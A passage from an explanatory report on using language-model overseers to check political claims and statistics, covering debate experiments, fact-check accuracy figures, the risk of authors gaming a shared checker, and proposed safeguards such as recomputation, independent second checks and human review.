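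The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two debaters but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The single adviser did the most harm when it argued confidently for a false claim and the judge had started out right. In those 140 sessions, only 49.3% of the judges kept the correct answer.

The researchers also used models to judge the debates. Without special instructions, the models were right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. When told to adopt the background and beliefs of particular human judges, they were right 78.5% of the time. This gain is surprising and needs replication, especially because the models may have learned about these Covid-19 claims during training.

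Even 78.5% is low for a choice between true and false, where guessing gets 50%. The debates also covered single statements, such as the claim that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones, rather than chains of statistics. Debate could work better for official figures because the judge can settle some disputes by running a query. If one debater says bills rose faster after 2024-25 and the other says they didn't, each can submit the dates and formula it used. But the judge should set the definitions first, as with RADAR.

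### Why use a model overseer at all?

Without a model, most political arguments would go unchecked. Hackenburg and colleagues' system checked its 466,769 claims between 1 April and 18 May 2025, or nearly 10,000 a day. A fact-checker spending ten minutes on each would need about 78,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. A model can also check a speech during a debate, when a correction is most useful.

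Many people already rely on models to check claims. *Fact-check?* cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. It also cites an earlier study in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. By that measure, the model was about as good as another professional, but the low agreement also suggests that many posts were hard to classify.

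Another advantage is that a model can write its check as code. A critic who doubts a fact-checker's calculation may have to reconstruct it from an article, but anyone can rerun a published query with a different starting year and see whether the result changes. This could make a model's check easier to dispute than a person's, as long as the model's result actually comes from the code.

The main argument against model overseers is that a popular one would make the same mistake in every argument that contained the same trap, whereas different human reviewers tend to miss different things. Authors could also learn to exploit these mistakes. A party could keep rewording a policy paper until it passed the overseer's check, and Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that describing a respectable method and adding precise statistics would help.

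The 20 wrong claims that the overseer approves in the illustration may be more harmful than before, because readers now believe that somebody has checked them. The 135 false alarms harm people whose claims were right. Speed makes both problems worse, since an overseer can publish thousands of verdicts before anybody notices a systematic error.

These objections are strongest against letting a model issue final verdicts on its own, and much weaker against using one to retrieve figures, write queries and decide which claims a person should see first.

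### Safeguards

The overseer should show the query and the source for every figure, with the labels and units recommended earlier for tables. Most of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample were real, so a link to a document that contains the number somewhere is not enough.

Software should then recompute all the figures, and the relationships between them, from the source data without access to the author's answer. For the argument about hidden charges, the program would multiply the rise in the average bill by the growth in the number of homes, which would show that the two together fully explain the rise in the total.

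Simple recalculation can catch errors that readers easily miss. Sinha and Shrestha give a macro-F1 of 58.98 for their best English system, but the three class scores in the same table (72.42, 12.74 and 88.77) average 57.98. One of the four numbers is probably a misprint. Their simpler system scored 58.78, so which system ranks higher on verdicts depends on which number is wrong.

For any comparison over time, the overseer should rerun the query with a fixed list of alternative baselines, following the earlier procedure for dates. If an argument links several comparisons, the overseer should change the baseline in all of them at once. An author who measures bills from 2012-13 and wages from 2022-23 may calculate both growth rates correctly and still make an invalid comparison, because the periods differ.

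A second check should fail in different ways from the first. Code is therefore a better second check on a model than a copy of the same model, and a model from another company falls somewhere in between. If two judges disagree, the overseer should report the disagreement instead of averaging their grades, since GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differed on more than a quarter of the papers they both graded.

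People should review claims that the overseer accepted as well as those it flagged. In the illustration, 20 of the 785 claims it didn't flag are wrong, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims would miss all of them. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 785 at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong claim, and can use the number found to estimate how many remain.

Reviewers should also record their own judgment before they see the overseer's. The annotators in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study worked without seeing the program's verdicts. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single wrong adviser led many people to abandon a correct answer, and a reviewer who starts from the model's explanation faces a similar risk.

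Finally, the overseer needs an "unresolved" verdict for claims the evidence doesn't settle, and it should send those claims to a person. If an argument's conclusion depends on an unresolved claim, the verdict on the whole argument should be unresolved too. In an example on the contest website, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026), GPT-4o mini checked a claim about a photograph and wrote repeatedly that the evidence didn't address it. But the task allows only the verdicts "true", "false" and "conflicting", so nine of the model's 15 attempts ended in "false" and the other six in "conflicting".
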